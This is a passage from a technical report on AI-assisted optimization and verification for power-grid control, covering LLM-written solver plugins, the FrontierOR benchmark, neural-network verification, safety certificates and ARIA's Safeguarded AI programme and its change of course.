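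Five new plugins passed a test for novelty. With a limit of two hours per problem, they solved five MIPLIB problems that SCIP could not solve without them, and none of them lost a problem that SCIP could already solve. For comparison, the upgrade from SCIP 9 to SCIP 10 added two solved problems on the MIPLIB benchmark. The benefit was uneven:

| Plugin's target | Problems with the pattern | Solved by default | Solved with plugin |
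|---|---|---|---|
| Choices that share a limited resource | 18 | 6 | 6 |
| Choices linked by a bottleneck | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Staff rosters | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| Generators with limits on how fast output can change | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Either-or conditions | 97 | 30 | 31 |

The first plugin more than doubled the average solving time on the six problems it could solve, from 168 to 375 seconds. Part of the slowdown could come from Python, which is slower than the language of SCIP's core. The agents had also looked for patterns in the same collection used for the final test, so the plugins may help less on new problems.

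These plugins do more than guide the search, because a faulty one could rule out the best plan. To test for this, the agents generated small problems, listed every feasible solution and checked that the plugin removed none of them. Such tests can find errors but cannot prove that a plugin is correct on a problem with thousands of variables. If a plugin wrote a certificate for each limit it tightened, a checker could reject the invalid limits.

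Language models have had more success on MIPLIB's open problems, for which nobody has yet proved an optimal solution. According to *RPX*, the LLM4MIP project resolved 52 of 217 open problems in 2026, using solvers with help from language models. Conventional methods have also made progress. Local-MIP's *MIPLIB Benchmark Records* lists ten open problems for which its local search method found the best solutions known so far. A better solution doesn't resolve a problem until someone proves it optimal, so the two counts measure different achievements.

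LLM4MIP's result is the strongest evidence here that language models can extend what solvers can do. Experts choose an approach to an open problem by studying its structure, and a language model can try many such approaches.

### Agents that design the whole algorithm

An agent can write an algorithm for one particular problem instead of helping a solver. *FrontierOR* (2026) tests this on 180 tasks from operations research papers, most of them from leading journals. The language model receives a description in words and writes a complete program, which may call Gurobi. The program runs on five large instances of each task, and the median task has about 40,000 variables. The program succeeds on an instance if its solution is feasible and within 1% of Gurobi's objective value, and it takes no longer than Gurobi. Both use one processor core and have a one-hour time limit.

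| Language model | Feasible | Feasible and within 1% | Also at least as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 69% | 60% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58% | 44% | 30% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46% | 42% | 26% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 47% | 38% | 25% |
| Kimi K3 | 39% | 35% | 23% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34% | 29% | 22% |

These results are from a single attempt, in which the language model could correct only errors that stopped the program from running. Almost all of Claude Fable 5's programs ran, so the main difficulty was producing good plans for large instances. Across the 12 language models, the most common faults were wrong or missing constraints and output in the wrong format.

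AI-written programs improved substantially when agents could test and revise them. On the 50 hardest tasks, Claude Fable 5's first programs succeeded on 51% of instances. Agents using GPT-5.6 Sol then revised these programs, testing up to 20 versions of each on one instance. On the other four instances, the success rate rose to 78% with the best of three methods and 76% with the other two. GPT-5.6 Sol's own first attempts had succeeded on only 9% of hard instances, so testing and revision mattered more than the first draft. However, the best method made the programs worse on seven of the 50 tasks, because changes that worked on the test instance did not always work on the others.

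The comparison with Gurobi favours the agents in one respect. Gurobi had to keep running until it had proved its plan optimal to within 0.01%, while an agent's program could stop as soon as it had a good plan. In the three-generator example, a program that found a plan for £6,060 would succeed even if it proved nothing about how close the plan was to optimal. This matters most on the hardest tasks, where Gurobi usually ran for the full hour.

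Gurobi's plans were not always a demanding standard either. On 52% of the large instances, Gurobi ran out of time before proving its plan optimal, and the median optimality gap in those cases was 24%. A plan within 1% of Gurobi's could therefore be far from the best. The agents have largely caught up with Gurobi at finding good plans for hard problems within an hour, provided they can test and revise their programs. The benchmark does not measure whether they can prove anything about those plans.

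*DecompGym* (2026) tests how well agents design decomposition algorithms, which split a large problem into smaller linked ones. A program may report "optimal" only if its own bounds prove it. The developers' reference programs proved optimality on 54 of 81 instances. On 24 of the other 27, they found an optimal plan but could not prove it optimal within their limits, which shows that even for experts, proving that a plan is optimal can be harder than finding it.

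A public contest will soon provide newer results. *The FrontierOR Challenge* (Wang, Hajek and colleagues, 2026) set out the rules in November, and the first stage opens on 4 January 2027 with 60 problems from the benchmark. The final, in February, will use new problems. In the main track, programs have at most five minutes per instance and cannot use commercial solvers. The score is the ratio between the program's objective value and a reference, with no points for bounds. The £6,600 plan would therefore score 6,000/6,600, or 0.91.

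### Use in data centres and gains from faster hardware

The best-known example of such a program in daily use is a scheduling rule from AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model writes programs and an automatic evaluator scores them. The rule assigns jobs to machines in a data centre. A poor assignment can leave a machine with free memory but no free processor time, so it cannot take another job. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that the rule recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources.

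At Google's scale, 0.7% is a large amount of hardware. The company can confirm the gain by measuring how much capacity is in use, but the measurement does not show how much more a perfect schedule would recover.

Solvers are also getting faster without learned models, partly by using graphics processors (GPUs), which do many simple calculations at once. Some GPU methods for linear programs alternate between adjusting the plan and adjusting the prices. For the three generators, such a method would raise the price when supply fell short of demand and lower it when supply exceeded demand. If the method stopped early, the formula above would still give a valid bound from its latest price. The formula also gives a valid bound from a price predicted by a neural network, so the prediction is useful only if its bound is tighter than the one the GPU method finds in the same time.

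GAMS's *Expanding the Focus* (2026) describes rapid progress in GPU heuristics for mixed-integer programs. It compares how quickly Nvidia's open-source cuOpt and established solvers find good solutions to 233 MIPLIB problems. At the time, the makers of commercial solvers had not yet adopted GPU heuristics.

Conventional engineering has produced some of the largest gains in this field, such as the HIPPO prototype's ninefold median speed-up on MISO's test cases. LLM4Branch's rules were 1.4 to 2.4 times faster than the default on medium-sized problems. The problems are too different to compare these results directly, but HIPPO was tested on a grid operator's own cases, while most of LLM4Branch's problems were randomly generated.

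### Does guaranteed-safe AI need this speed?

None of these tools requires a world model or a safety specification. A bakery could use them to schedule its ovens, and most of their developers just wanted faster solvers. AI in general therefore contributes this speed, though guaranteed-safe AI could benefit from it.

Grid operators could use any time AI saves to make their models more detailed and therefore more faithful. The evidence that AI can save them time is still limited. The tests above did not use a grid operator's full model, and the plugin for generators solved neither of the two problems in which it found its pattern.

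Exponential growth also limits how much more detail a faster search can handle. A solver that had to check every on/off pattern would take twice as long for each extra switch, so a tenfold speed-up would allow only three more. Real solvers avoid checking most patterns by exploiting the structure of the problem. An algorithm designed for one operator's problem could therefore allow more extra detail than a general speed-up.

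For guaranteed-safe AI, it matters whether the AI speeds up the search for plans or for bounds. A specification that only requires supply to equal demand needs no bound on cost, so finding feasible plans faster is enough.

A safety claim that covers many situations needs a bound. Suppose an operator wants to show that A and B can meet any demand up to 210 MW. A solver can search for the demand that causes the largest shortage, and here it would find a shortage of 10 MW. A heuristic that tried only demands up to 190 MW would find no shortage, but that would not show that A and B can meet higher demands. To establish safety, the solver must prove an upper bound of zero on the shortage.

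Hou and colleagues also tested 80 neural network verification problems, which can involve the same kind of search. SCIP's default rule solved 72 within the hour, with an average time of 66 seconds. The language model's rule solved all 80, with an average of 35 seconds.

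## Certifying a learned controller instead of a single plan

A solver's certificate covers one plan for one set of data, so if demand rises from 150 MW to 151 MW, the operator needs a new plan and a new proof. A guarantee about a learned controller has to hold for every demand that could occur. The formal proofs that Dalrymple and colleagues describe hold for all inputs, which is the clearest technical difference between their proposal and certified optimization.

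### A rule for every demand up to 200 MW

Suppose A and B are both on, and a controller calculates their outputs from the demand *d*:

> *b* = max(0, *d* − 100)
>
> *a* = *d* − *b*

A supplies the first 100 MW and B supplies the rest, so supply always equals demand. Two cases prove that both units stay within their limits at every demand from 0 to 200 MW:

> If 0 ≤ *d* ≤ 100, then *b* = 0 and *a* = *d*, which is between 0 and 100
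>
> If 100 ≤ *d* ≤ 200, then *a* = 100 and *b* = *d* − 100, which is between 0 and 100

The guarantee fails just above 200 MW. At 201 MW, the controller would assign B 101 MW, 1 MW more than it can produce.

Testing every whole number from 0 to 200 could not replace this proof. The gaps between the tests are harmless for this rule, but a large neural network can behave badly in a small region that no test reaches.

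### Writing a neural network as a mixed-integer program

The function max(0, *z*) is called a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, and is a common building block of neural networks. Each neuron adds up weighted inputs to get *z*, then passes on max(0, *z*). The rule for B is therefore a network with a single neuron.

A mixed-integer program can represent this neuron exactly, using one binary variable *s*. For demands from 0 to 200 MW, *z* = *d* − 100 lies between −100 and 100:

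> *b* ≥ 0 and *b* ≥ *z*
>
> *b* ≤ 100*s*
>
> *b* ≤ *z* + 100(1 − *s*)

If *s* is 1, the constraints force *b* to equal *z*, which is possible only if *z* is not negative. If *s* is 0, they force *b* to be 0, which is possible only if *z* is not positive.

A solver can now search for the worst demand by maximizing *b* − 100, the amount by which B exceeds its limit. The previous section used the same kind of search to find the largest shortage. For demands between 0 and 200 MW, the maximum is zero, which proves that B stays within its limit.

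Operations research tools can therefore verify the network. Since the program is linear, an exact solver could even produce a certificate, although it would describe the network in exact arithmetic and the real network rounds its numbers. The difficulty is scale, since a network with 150 neurons has up to 1.4 × 10⁴⁵ on/off patterns. *Bound Tightening using Rolling-Horizon Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (2024) notes that mixed-integer solvers can in principle settle such questions completely for many kinds of network, but that this takes a lot of computation.

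### Worst cases in networks that imitate a power flow solver

A neural network can learn to imitate the optimizer that sets generator outputs, and it answers much faster. Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, calculated how badly such networks could break the grid's limits. They used the linear DC model and networks with three layers of 50 neurons, and let each load vary between 60% and 100% of its maximum. The table shows how far the networks exceeded generator limits, averaged over five networks per grid:

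| Grid | Maximum total demand (MW) | Average on test data (MW) | Worst of 100,000 samples (MW) | Worst case found by solver (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 buses | 315 | 0.07 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| 57 buses | 1,251 | 0.24 | 4.2 | 23.7 |
| 118 buses | 4,242 | 8.21 | 149.4 | 997.8 |
| 300 buses | 23,526 | 15.33 | 474.5 | 3,658.5 |

On the 118-bus grid, the worst case was nearly a quarter of maximum demand, 6.7 times the worst found in the samples. An operator who relied on the test average would not have foreseen it.

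The calculations averaged about five minutes on a laptop. But proving how far a network's plan could be from the optimal one took 25.6 minutes on the 118-bus grid and did not finish within three hours on the two largest grids.

The true worst cases may be higher than those in the table. To reduce the number of binary variables, Venzke and colleagues fixed the 56.5% of neurons that were always on or always off in their samples. An unusual pattern of demand could still switch one of these neurons, and the solver's search would have excluded that case.

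The worst cases occurred at the edges of the permitted range of demand, which suggests training the network on a wider range than the operator will use it for. On three of the grids, cutting 8 percentage points from each end of the permitted range reduced every worst case to below 20% of its original value.

The AC equations make exact verification much harder because they make the program nonlinear. *Global Performance Guarantees for Neural Network Models of AC Power Flow* (Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis, 2022) cites an earlier study that could not find the worst line overload on a 39-bus grid within five hours.

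### Faster proofs from straight-line bounds

Newer verifiers avoid most of the binary variables by enclosing each ReLU between two straight lines. For the rule above, with demand between 0 and 200 MW, the lines are:

> *α*(*d* − 100) ≤ *b* ≤ *d*/2, for any slope *α* from 0 to 1

Since *a* = *d* − *b*, the upper line proves that *a* is at least *d*/2, so it is never negative. The lower line proves that *a* is at most 200 − 100*α*. With a slope of 0, this limit is 200 MW, too weak to show that A stays within its capacity, but a slope of 1 lowers it to 100 MW. As with a badly chosen dual price, a badly chosen slope gives a weaker bound but never a false one.

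The leading tool of this kind, α,β-CROWN, tunes the slopes automatically. If the bound is still too weak, it splits the problem into cases, as in branch and bound. It can also stop without deciding, and *Toward AI Trustworthiness* (2026) lists "unknown" as a possible answer alongside "true" and "false".

Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, used this tool on AC grids with 57 to 793 buses. They also added a fast version of the bounds to the training loss to reduce the worst case along with the average error. On the largest grid, this lowered the proved limit on voltage violations from 53 times the nominal voltage to 0.35 times. The worst violation in 5,000 test samples was 0.05 times, so the true worst case lies between 0.05 and 0.35. Giraud and colleagues accept that the limit may have to fall further before operators can use such a network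 widely.

The verified limits also don't cover the balance of supply and demand at each bus. On the 793-bus grid, the network's average error at individual loads was about 15%. The network was tens of thousands of times faster than a conventional solver, but its plans did not reliably meet the safety requirement in the three-generator example.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that α,β-CROWN settled 68 of 69 AC power flow problems in July 2026, with 62 proofs and six counterexamples. The networks had up to 402 inputs, but each problem covered only changes around one known pattern of demand and allowed small violations.

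Verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition, including the winner, α,β-CROWN, gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had no such errors, although its developers describe it as "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI wrote the code. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring proofs that others can check as a longer-term goal, so certification is less advanced here than in mixed-integer programming.

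### Guarantees for a sequence of actions

The rule for A and B treats each demand separately, but many controllers act repeatedly, and each action affects the next state. Suppose a power swing of *x* MW on a line grows by 20% every second unless a controller counteracts it. The controller's correction, *u*, is 70% of the swing, up to a maximum of 10 MW in either direction:

> next *x* = 1.2*x* − *u*

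A standard way to prove that such a system settles down is to find a Lyapunov function, a function *V* that is zero at the desired state, positive everywhere else in a region, and lower after every step. Here, *V* can be the size of the swing, |*x*|. Swings of up to 14.3 MW halve every second. For larger ones, the controller is at its maximum and the next swing is 1.2|*x*| − 10, which is smaller than |*x*| only if |*x*| is below 50, so the proof covers every swing below 50 MW. A swing of 51 MW would grow to 51.2 MW and keep growing.

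An engineer may not be able to guess a suitable *V* for a complicated system, so researchers train a neural network to serve as *V*, often together with the controller. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how a verifier can check the last condition, *V*(next *x*) < *V*(*x*), by dividing the region into boxes and bounding the change in *V* in each box. Researchers can then use any counterexample in further training.

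Sometimes it is enough to stay out of danger. A barrier certificate is a function *B* with three properties:

- *B* is at most zero at every starting state.
- *B* is above zero at every unsafe state.
- If *B* is at most zero now, it will be at most zero after the next step.

Suppose swings start at 30 MW or less, and the line disconnects above 40 MW. Then *B* = |*x*| − 40 works, because the controller reduces a 40 MW swing to 38 MW. It would still work if random shocks added as much as 2 MW every second.

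With shocks of 8 MW, upwards or downwards with equal probability, a 40 MW swing could jump to 46 MW and this certificate would fail. A reach-avoid supermartingale can still bound the probability of trouble. It is a function *V* that is never negative and meets three conditions:

> *V* ≤ 1 at every starting state
>
> *V* ≥ 1/(1 − *p*) at every unsafe state
>
> until the system reaches its target, and while *V* ≤ 1/(1 − *p*), the average value of *V* after the next step is lower than its current value by at least a fixed amount

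With probability at least *p*, the system then reaches its target without entering an unsafe state. Suppose the swing starts at up to 20 MW and the target is a swing of at most 10 MW. With *V* = |*x*|/20, *V* is above 2 in every unsafe state, so *p* is 50%. The third condition holds because the swing shrinks by at least 2 MW on average.

This guarantee is valid but very weak. From 20 MW, the true risk of disconnection is only about 1%, since it usually takes seven bad shocks in a row. A function with a better shape would give a tighter bound, and a neural network can represent many more shapes than a hand-written formula.

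Verifiers can still handle only small systems. The competition's control problems had two to six state variables. Two tools settled all 80 stability problems for a simulated quadrotor with six variables, but the model of the quadrotor was a small neural network trained to approximate its motion. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) proves stability for a system with three variables, an iron ball held at a set height. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) extends the mixed-integer approach to quadratic certificates and leaves larger systems to future work. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) also calls larger systems an open challenge.

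Much of the difficulty comes from dividing the region into boxes. If a verifier needs eight intervals for each variable, six variables give about 262,000 boxes, which a graphics processor can handle in batches. Twenty variables would give more than 10¹⁸ boxes.

### Checking actions as they happen

An operator can also leave the network unverified and check each of its actions. Suppose demand is 150 MW and the network proposes 95 MW from A and 45 MW from B. A simple program detects the 10 MW shortfall and instead uses the rule from the start of this section, which gives 100 MW and 50 MW. That rule is safe for every demand up to 200 MW, so the whole system is too, however poor the network is. Checking one plan at a time can therefore support a guarantee for all states, provided the backup controller has one.

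When actions affect later states, the program also has to check that the backup could still take over after the next step. With shocks of up to 2 MW, the controller above can contain any swing of up to 40 MW. Suppose the swing is 35 MW and a learned controller proposes a correction of 3 MW to reduce wear on the equipment. The next swing could reach 1.2 × 35 − 3 + 2 = 41 MW, so the backup would take over and apply its full 10 MW. The program would allow a correction of 5 MW, because the next swing could then reach only 39 MW.

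Another option is to repair the network's output. *Optimization Learning* (Van Hentenryck, 2025) describes networks with an extra layer that turns their predictions into feasible plans. This is easiest for quantities the operator controls directly. Giraud and colleagues point out that a program can simply cap a generator's output at its limit, whereas voltages and line flows depend on the whole grid.

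*Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch* (2025) argues that using verification to decide whether a network is fit for use is too pessimistic, because a network's worst case is often orders of magnitude worse than its average. Checking each answer avoids this problem. A second network's predicted dual prices can bound how far each plan's cost is above the optimum, as in the previous section, and a conventional solver can take over whenever that bound is too large. The operator then gets most of the network's speed, except on the cases that need the solver.

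Run-time checks still need a model that predicts the next state. If swings actually grew by 30% every second, the program would approve the 5 MW correction and the swing could reach 42.5 MW. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) criticizes neural certificates and "shields", which block unsafe actions, for relying on strong assumptions. Some of these methods need an accurate model of everything relevant to safety, some need fully known dynamics, and others do not scale.

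### Have control engineers already done this?

Operations research can also produce guarantees for whole regions. Parametric programming solves an optimization problem for every value of an input at once. For A and B, with both units on, two lines prove the lowest running cost at every demand up to 200 MW:

> If 0 ≤ *d* ≤ 100: cost = 20*a* + 50*b* ≥ 20(*a* + *b*) = 20*d*
>
> If 100 ≤ *d* ≤ 200: cost = 50(*a* + *b*) − 30*a* ≥ 50*d* − 3,000, because *a* ≤ 100

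The rule *b* = max(0, *d* − 100) achieves both minimums. Parametric programming would therefore have produced the same controller without any training, along with a proof that it is both safe and the cheapest.

Control engineers use the same idea in explicit model predictive control. Ordinary model predictive control, which Raman and colleagues used for temporal rules, replans by solving an optimization problem after every step. The explicit version solves the problem in advance for all states in a region. For linear systems with linear or quadratic costs, the result is a table that splits the region into smaller ones and lists a linear rule for each. Engineers were computing such tables by the early 2000s, long before anyone proposed guaranteed-safe AI.

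One argument for learned controllers is that the tables grow too quickly. Each region corresponds to a different set of limits that the plan has reached. Three generators over 24 hours have 144 upper and lower output limits, which form about 2 × 10⁴³ possible sets. Most of these sets can never occur, but the table can still become far too large to compute or store. A neural network can also have a huge number of linear pieces, but Venzke and colleagues' network for the 118-bus grid needed only about 11,000 weights, most of them zero.

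But storing a controller compactly does not make it easy to verify. For systems with six or fewer variables, like those in the competition, an explicit table is sometimes practical too. The argument about size is more convincing for power flow, where networks have hundreds of inputs, but the proved limits there are still too loose for an operator to rely on.

Neural networks have a clearer advantage when the input is an image or text. Explicit model predictive control needs a measured state, such as demand in megawatts, whereas a network can work directly from camera images. One set of problems in the competition involves a controller that uses such images to steer a taxiing aircraft. Nobody can define the set of images the camera might produce, so the researchers trained a second network to generate an image from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers for other conditions.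 The verifier then treated the two networks as one with only four inputs. The task in each problem was to determine whether the controller stayed close to a simpler linear rule, and nine tools settled all 60 problems. But the proofs cover only images that the second network can generate, which may not include the view through a dirty lens.

Proofs about text have a similar gap. In the competition's language problems, a language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small network sorts the result into one of two classes. The verifier can prove that the small network gives the right answer throughout a region that contains many paraphrases of a sentence. The proof does not cover the language model, which could still place a new paraphrase outside the region.

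## What guaranteed-safe AI asked for and what its main programme did

Learned controllers are the clearest difference between guaranteed-safe AI and certified optimization, but the 2024 definition does not require them. It covers any AI system with a suitable guarantee, so an ordinary dispatch program might already qualify.

### The definition applied to a dispatch program

One version of the three-generator example, described earlier, has unit A supplying the town over two lines, each rated at 70 MW, and requires the grid to survive the loss of either line. The solver schedules A at 70 MW and B at 80 MW, for £6,900, and a separate program checks the plan against every constraint.

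Dalrymple and colleagues set three conditions. The safety specification must express how much risk society accepts. The verifier must provide a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification in the world model. The world model must include every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of caution.

The dispatch program meets the condition on the verifier. Dalrymple and colleagues accept a guarantee about a system's output in place of one about the system itself, and they do not restrict how the system is built. They also say that automated planners can serve as "self-verifying AI systems" because they can generate plans that satisfy a formal safety specification. A solver followed by a feasibility check does the same for a grid.

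The condition on risk is harder to judge, because the rule about losing one line contains no probability. Suppose each line is out for one hour in 1,000, independently of the other. The chance that both are out at once at some point in a year is then about 0.9%. If a storm also brings down both lines about once a decade, the yearly risk rises to about 10%. With both lines out, the town would be at least 50 MW short until C started, yet the plan would still satisfy the rule. The formal version of the definition allows a pass-or-fail specification, so the rule meets it. An operator who wanted to limit the risk would have to add a chance constraint.

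Whether the program meets the condition on the world model depends on the specification. If the specification requires only that no line exceed its rating in the linear network model, that model contains everything relevant. If it requires that customers keep their power, the world model must also include voltage, oscillations and the equipment that disconnects generators. An operator can therefore meet the condition by narrowing the specification, but it then covers fewer of the risks that matter to the public.

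The linear model is not cautious either, because it assumes nominal voltage and can therefore approve a plan that overloads a line. A line heats up according to its current, which is power divided by voltage if no reactive power flows. After one line fails, the other can carry 70 MW at nominal voltage but only 66.5 MW at 95% of that voltage. A more cautious model would limit A to 66.5 MW and raise the cost by £105, to £7,005. The operator would still need evidence that the voltage never falls below 95%.

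### How high a dispatch program scores

Dalrymple and colleagues also rank approaches to each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked. World models range from level 0 to level 5. A trained black-box simulator is at level 1, a model that human experts have fully audited at level 3, and a model formally verified against the laws of physics at level 4. Specifications range from 0 to 7 and verifiers from 0 to 10. Dalrymple's 2024 programme thesis sets target levels for world models and verifiers. The table compares these targets with the levels of a dispatch program that engineers wrote and audited by hand.

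| Component | Dispatch program | Level | Programme's target |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | Audited equations for generators and lines | About 3 | 2 to 4 |
| Specification | Hand-written rules for a few properties | 3 | None given |
| Verifier | Exact check of the plan against every constraint | 9 | 7 to 9 |

Level 10 requires a proof short enough for a person to read and check. The verifier would reach that level for the three generators, but only level 9 for a plan with hundreds of thousands of constraints.

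The world model can't reach level 4 while it uses the linear approximation. A level 4 model has to allow for everything that physics allows, but by the theorem in the background section, no plan feasible in the standard linear model satisfies the AC equations. Levels can also vary within one model. If the demand figure came from a neural network that nobody could inspect, that part would be at level 1.

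By these measures, a carefully audited dispatch program was in the programme's target range before the programme began. Such a program lacks breadth, because its specification covers only a few properties and its world model covers only the physics those properties need.

### Branch and bound as one kind of proof

The programme planned to use the proofs that optimizers already produce. Dalrymple's thesis lists branch-and-bound certificates among useful proof types and cites the paper in which Cheung, Gleixner and Steffy introduced the VIPR format. Nora Ammann kept branch and bound on the list in the May 2026 revision.

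The list also includes the barrier certificates and reach-avoid supermartingales described in the previous section. Dalrymple wanted a single proof language that would cover as many of these types as possible. Suppose the operator wants to prove that the £6,900 plan is the cheapest and that a controller will keep power swings on the line below 40 MW. The first claim needs a VIPR certificate and the second a barrier certificate, because neither type can prove both. VIPR, for example, can't express a swing that changes from second to second. Today, the operator would have to check the two proofs separately, then confirm by hand that they rest on the same assumptions about the line. A shared language could make that confirmation part of the proof.

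This was still a research goal. One of the open questions in the thesis was how to express branch-and-bound arguments in the programme's mathematical framework.

### The case that the programme set out to make

ARIA backed the programme, called Safeguarded AI, with £59 million. Dalrymple wanted leading AI developers to agree to use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative safety guarantees, and the work on grids and supply chains was a means to that end. In his simplified model of their choice, such an agreement becomes realistic if the safe route takes less than 15 years and yields more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI along the way. He put the prevailing expectation at about 30 years and 3%. Useful industrial products would help to change that expectation.

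In its August 2024 call for applications, part of Dalrymple's programme, ARIA therefore set out to rebut the objection that guaranteed-safe AI would offer "no additional economic value beyond mainstream AI". That comparison is between two kinds of AI and leaves out operations research. But ARIA also asked for tools that would improve on the performance and robustness of existing operations, which at a large grid operator means improving on a commercial solver. In the original three-generator example, a certified controller that always ran generators A and C together would be more dependable than a chatbot, but its £6,600 plan would cost £600 an hour more than the solver's.

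The call favoured well-understood problems. Scientists should already agree on how the system works, and small measurement errors should not make it unpredictable. There should be an existing method for large cases that the new tool could try to outperform. Ideally, the problem would be hard because "there's just a lot of moving parts". Other criteria were that unreliability was keeping AI out of the field, and that success would be worth billions of pounds. The suggested applications included real-time power dispatch, delivery routing, bus dispatch and construction scheduling.

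Applicants also needed a series of problems of increasing size. In Dalrymple's thesis, the series runs from a nearly trivial case to one whose solution would be a "game-changer". For unit commitment, the easiest problem would be the three-generator example, and the hardest might be a network of MISO's size with the full AC equations, for which tight bounds are not yet available.

The first phase offered £5.4 million to about ten teams, which were to write their models by hand or find existing ones. A second phase of just over £8 million would then fund two to four teams to build products. The most ambitious goal was for an operator to be using one of these products by 2028. AI tools for writing models would arrive only in the second phase, so the pilots were not meant to test whether AI makes modelling cheaper.

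### The grid and supply-chain pilots

In April 2025, the University of Oxford (2025) announced two of the pilots, one on verifying AI that runs business processes and one on electricity grids. The grid pilot, SAGEflex, concerned grid-edge devices, which are small equipment, such as batteries, located near customers instead of at power stations. According to the university, slight changes in how people use these devices could provide as much flexibility as several large power plants. But scheduling them all centrally would take too much computation and communication.

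Suppose 50,000 home batteries, each able to supply 1 kilowatt, replaced B's 50 MW in the £6,000 plan. Scheduling them individually for a day would take 1.2 million on/off variables, compared with 28,464 in the earlier example of 593 generators over 48 hours. The operator could instead broadcast a price and let each battery respond. But if all the batteries switched on at the same price, a small price change could add or remove 50 MW at once, and A might not be able to adjust in time.

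An alternative is multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which many AI agents learn by trial and error to coordinate their actions, and might learn, for example, to switch on at different times. According to the University of Oxford, grid operators have not adopted the method because it lacks safety guarantees. SAGEflex, which ran from February 2025 to May 2026, aimed to address this. The guarantee has to cover the combined behaviour of thousands of separate decision-makers, so a certificate for one central plan would not help.

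The choice of problem matters because learned agents do badly on ordinary unit commitment, where a solver can plan centrally. In *Reinforcement learning on the EPRI AI-ccelerating Unit Commitment benchmark*, Pramita and O'Sullivan (2026) report that agents trained from scratch to schedule 51 generators produced plans costing 39% to 64% more than the optimum, although a better-trained policy made the solver several times faster.

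The supply-chain pilot was SAILS, whose interviews with pharmaceutical staff are discussed in the section on data. The start-up HASH also built a library of mathematical models of supply-chain processes. According to ARIA's page on Dalrymple's programme, HASH identified the most promising uses for guaranteed-safe AI and is building tools with industrial partners.

ARIA's page lists no tool in daily use and no measured saving from any of the pilots. In the first phase, ARIA asked for test problems, data, evaluation methods and a credible route to deployment, not for tools in use or measured savings. The interviews and model library fit that request and are evidence of what industry needs, but they do not show that a guaranteed-safe system can outperform a solver.

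### The change of course

In November 2025, ARIA stopped the programme's machine-learning strand, for which it had set aside £18 million. The strand would have paid a single organization to adapt AI systems for building models, finding proofs and training controllers. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general-purpose AI had improved faster than he expected. He now thought many of these capabilities would soon arrive without ARIA's help, and that ARIA would probably have found no team worth funding.

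ARIA later cancelled the second phase of the applications strand as well, although it let the existing pilots finish and considered extending a few of them. The demonstrations were meant to show that developers could release powerful AI more safely inside a guaranteed system than through a general-purpose chat service. According to ARIA's page on Dalrymple's programme, this plan relied on the possibility that developers would not make high-risk AI openly available. ARIA considered this hypothesis disproved because progress had been so fast. It chose to focus on cybersecurity, where it thought the need for guaranteed tools was most urgent.

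Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple as director, gave a further reason in the May 2026 revision of Dalrymple's thesis: international agreement on guaranteed-safe deployment had become less likely to come in time, so the programme would try to make society more resilient instead. The £18 million went to an open-source toolkit that large numbers of AI agents could use to write models and proofs. Energy dispatch, transport routing, supply chains and construction scheduling are still listed as possible uses. The programme ends in late 2027, and Ammann has left open whether there will be another call for applications before then.

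None of these reasons concerns operations research. ARIA did not conclude that solvers had made guaranteed-safe AI unnecessary, or that AI had failed to improve on them. The second phase would have compared AI-assisted models and controllers with existing operations, but it was cancelled, so the programme has no result that settles either question.

The move to cybersecurity does, however, avoid much of the difficulty with faithful models. The 2024 call in Dalrymple's programme had excluded verified software because AI researchers already considered it possible and valuable. It also said that software needs no separate world model, because the specification already implies one. Dalrymple suggested a formally verified firewall as a first demonstration for the new toolkit. The firewall's code is itself a formal object, so a proof can refer to it directly, although the hardware it runs on could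 still fail in ways the proof does not cover. A proof about unit A, by contrast, refers to someone's description of a power station. ARIA did not give this difference as a reason for the change.

### Were the problems already solved?

Sceptics object that the programme chose fields where the problem was largely solved. The 2024 criteria partly support this objection. If scientists understand a system, can predict its behaviour and already have a way to manage it, operations researchers have probably modelled it. A new tool then has little room to find better plans for the same model. Large grid operators, for example, already get schedules within about 0.1% of the optimum.

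The criteria are easier to defend as a way of measuring progress, because without a baseline nobody could tell whether the new tool was better. The call also allowed for baselines that were approximate or expensive, and the linear network model is approximate. Most of the potential gain is therefore in more accurate models and in tasks that central solvers cannot handle. SAGEflex, the grid pilot that ARIA funded, addresses a task that central solvers cannot handle, so the objection is weaker against it than against the call's examples of dispatch and routing.

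Other critics, such as Andrew Dickson, argue that the main obstacle is the lack of faithful models. On this view, better proofs would add little, because a proof cannot correct what the model leaves out. The earlier example supports this concern, since no proof about the model would have revealed that B's 60 MW minimum was missing.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that every approach to safety relies on assumptions. They also give a reply specific to dangerous AI. The most worrying scenarios involve an AI that can carry out complicated plans very reliably, and they reason that if an AI could do that, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible.

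This inference is weaker than it seems, because an attack requires less knowledge than a defence. An attacker might be able to black out the three-generator town knowing only that both of A's lines hang from the same pylons, whereas the operator must know about every such weakness to prove that the town is safe. An AI's knowledge could also be accurate but impossible for people to inspect. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that accuracy may trade off against interpretability when a model includes human behaviour.

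### A general workflow for AI that nobody trusts

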